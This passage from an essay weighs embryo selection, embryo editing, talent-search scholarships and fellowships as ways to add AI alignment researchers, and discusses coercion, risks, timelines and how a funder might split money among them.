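He firmly opposes coercion. He wants a "motivational firewall" between his own hope that enhanced people will reduce the risk from AI and parents' choices, so that nobody uses humanity's needs to pressure them. This is a good principle, but if parents choose freely and children grow up free to become doctors or violinists, the share who go into alignment may be well below the one in ten assumed above.

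Editing an embryo could introduce a mistake that harms a person who would otherwise have been healthy, and that person could pass the mistake on to their children. Selection doesn't add this risk because it picks from the embryos a couple would have had anyway. Safety trials can reduce the risk from editing, but they would add to the delay.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry about a power grab by enhanced researchers. As precautions, they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise intelligence slowly, and put the researchers in a well-designed institution. Selecting for altruism is easier with adults than with embryos, since nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic.

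Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, as might a brilliant programmer found through a talent search. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes need more new ideas than bad ones do, so extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. He adds that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously cleverer than them. Nobel laureates have already warned about AI without stopping its development, so this effect may be small.

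Talent search has ethical problems besides the loss to poorer countries. A funder who offers a poor seventeen-year-old her only way to study abroad has a lot of power over her. If the offer depends on her working on alignment, she may accept without believing in the work, and then have to compete for jobs in a field that turns away most applicants. Scholarships without conditions are fairer, but they send fewer people into alignment, which raises the cost per researcher. Respecting people's freedom raises the cost per researcher for enhancement too.

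One advantage of talent search is that a scholarship helps someone who already exists and can say whether she wants it. Embryo selection mostly changes which child is born, so it is hard to say that it has made anyone's life better.

### Paying for both

Benson-Tilsen argues for funding enhancement partly because few people work on it. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation, or the third on speeding up human intelligence amplification. The comparison understates the work companies are already doing, since venture capitalists put $496 million into American fertility businesses in 2022. But most of that money was for cheaper IVF and other services, and little of it would have gone towards the hardest steps in germline engineering.

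Fellowships are the cheapest way to add researchers, but they can't use unlimited money. At $125,000 per person, $100 million would in theory add 800 people, more than the entire technical field had in 2025, but there would not be enough mentors or jobs for them. A funder who kept adding places would soon be supporting weaker applicants under worse supervision, and further money might do more good in a scholarship fund or a stem cell laboratory.

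Which strategy helps also depends on when AI arrives. Trained adults are the only recruits who help if it arrives within a few years. Teenagers help if it takes ten years, and enhanced children help only if it takes several decades or governments halt its development. A funder who thinks AI will probably arrive soon could reasonably put most of the money into adults now, some into teenagers who already care about alignment, and a small share into germline engineering research that companies have no reason to fund. That small share could achieve a lot because few others fund this research, and the funder could increase it quickly if a halt began to look likely.
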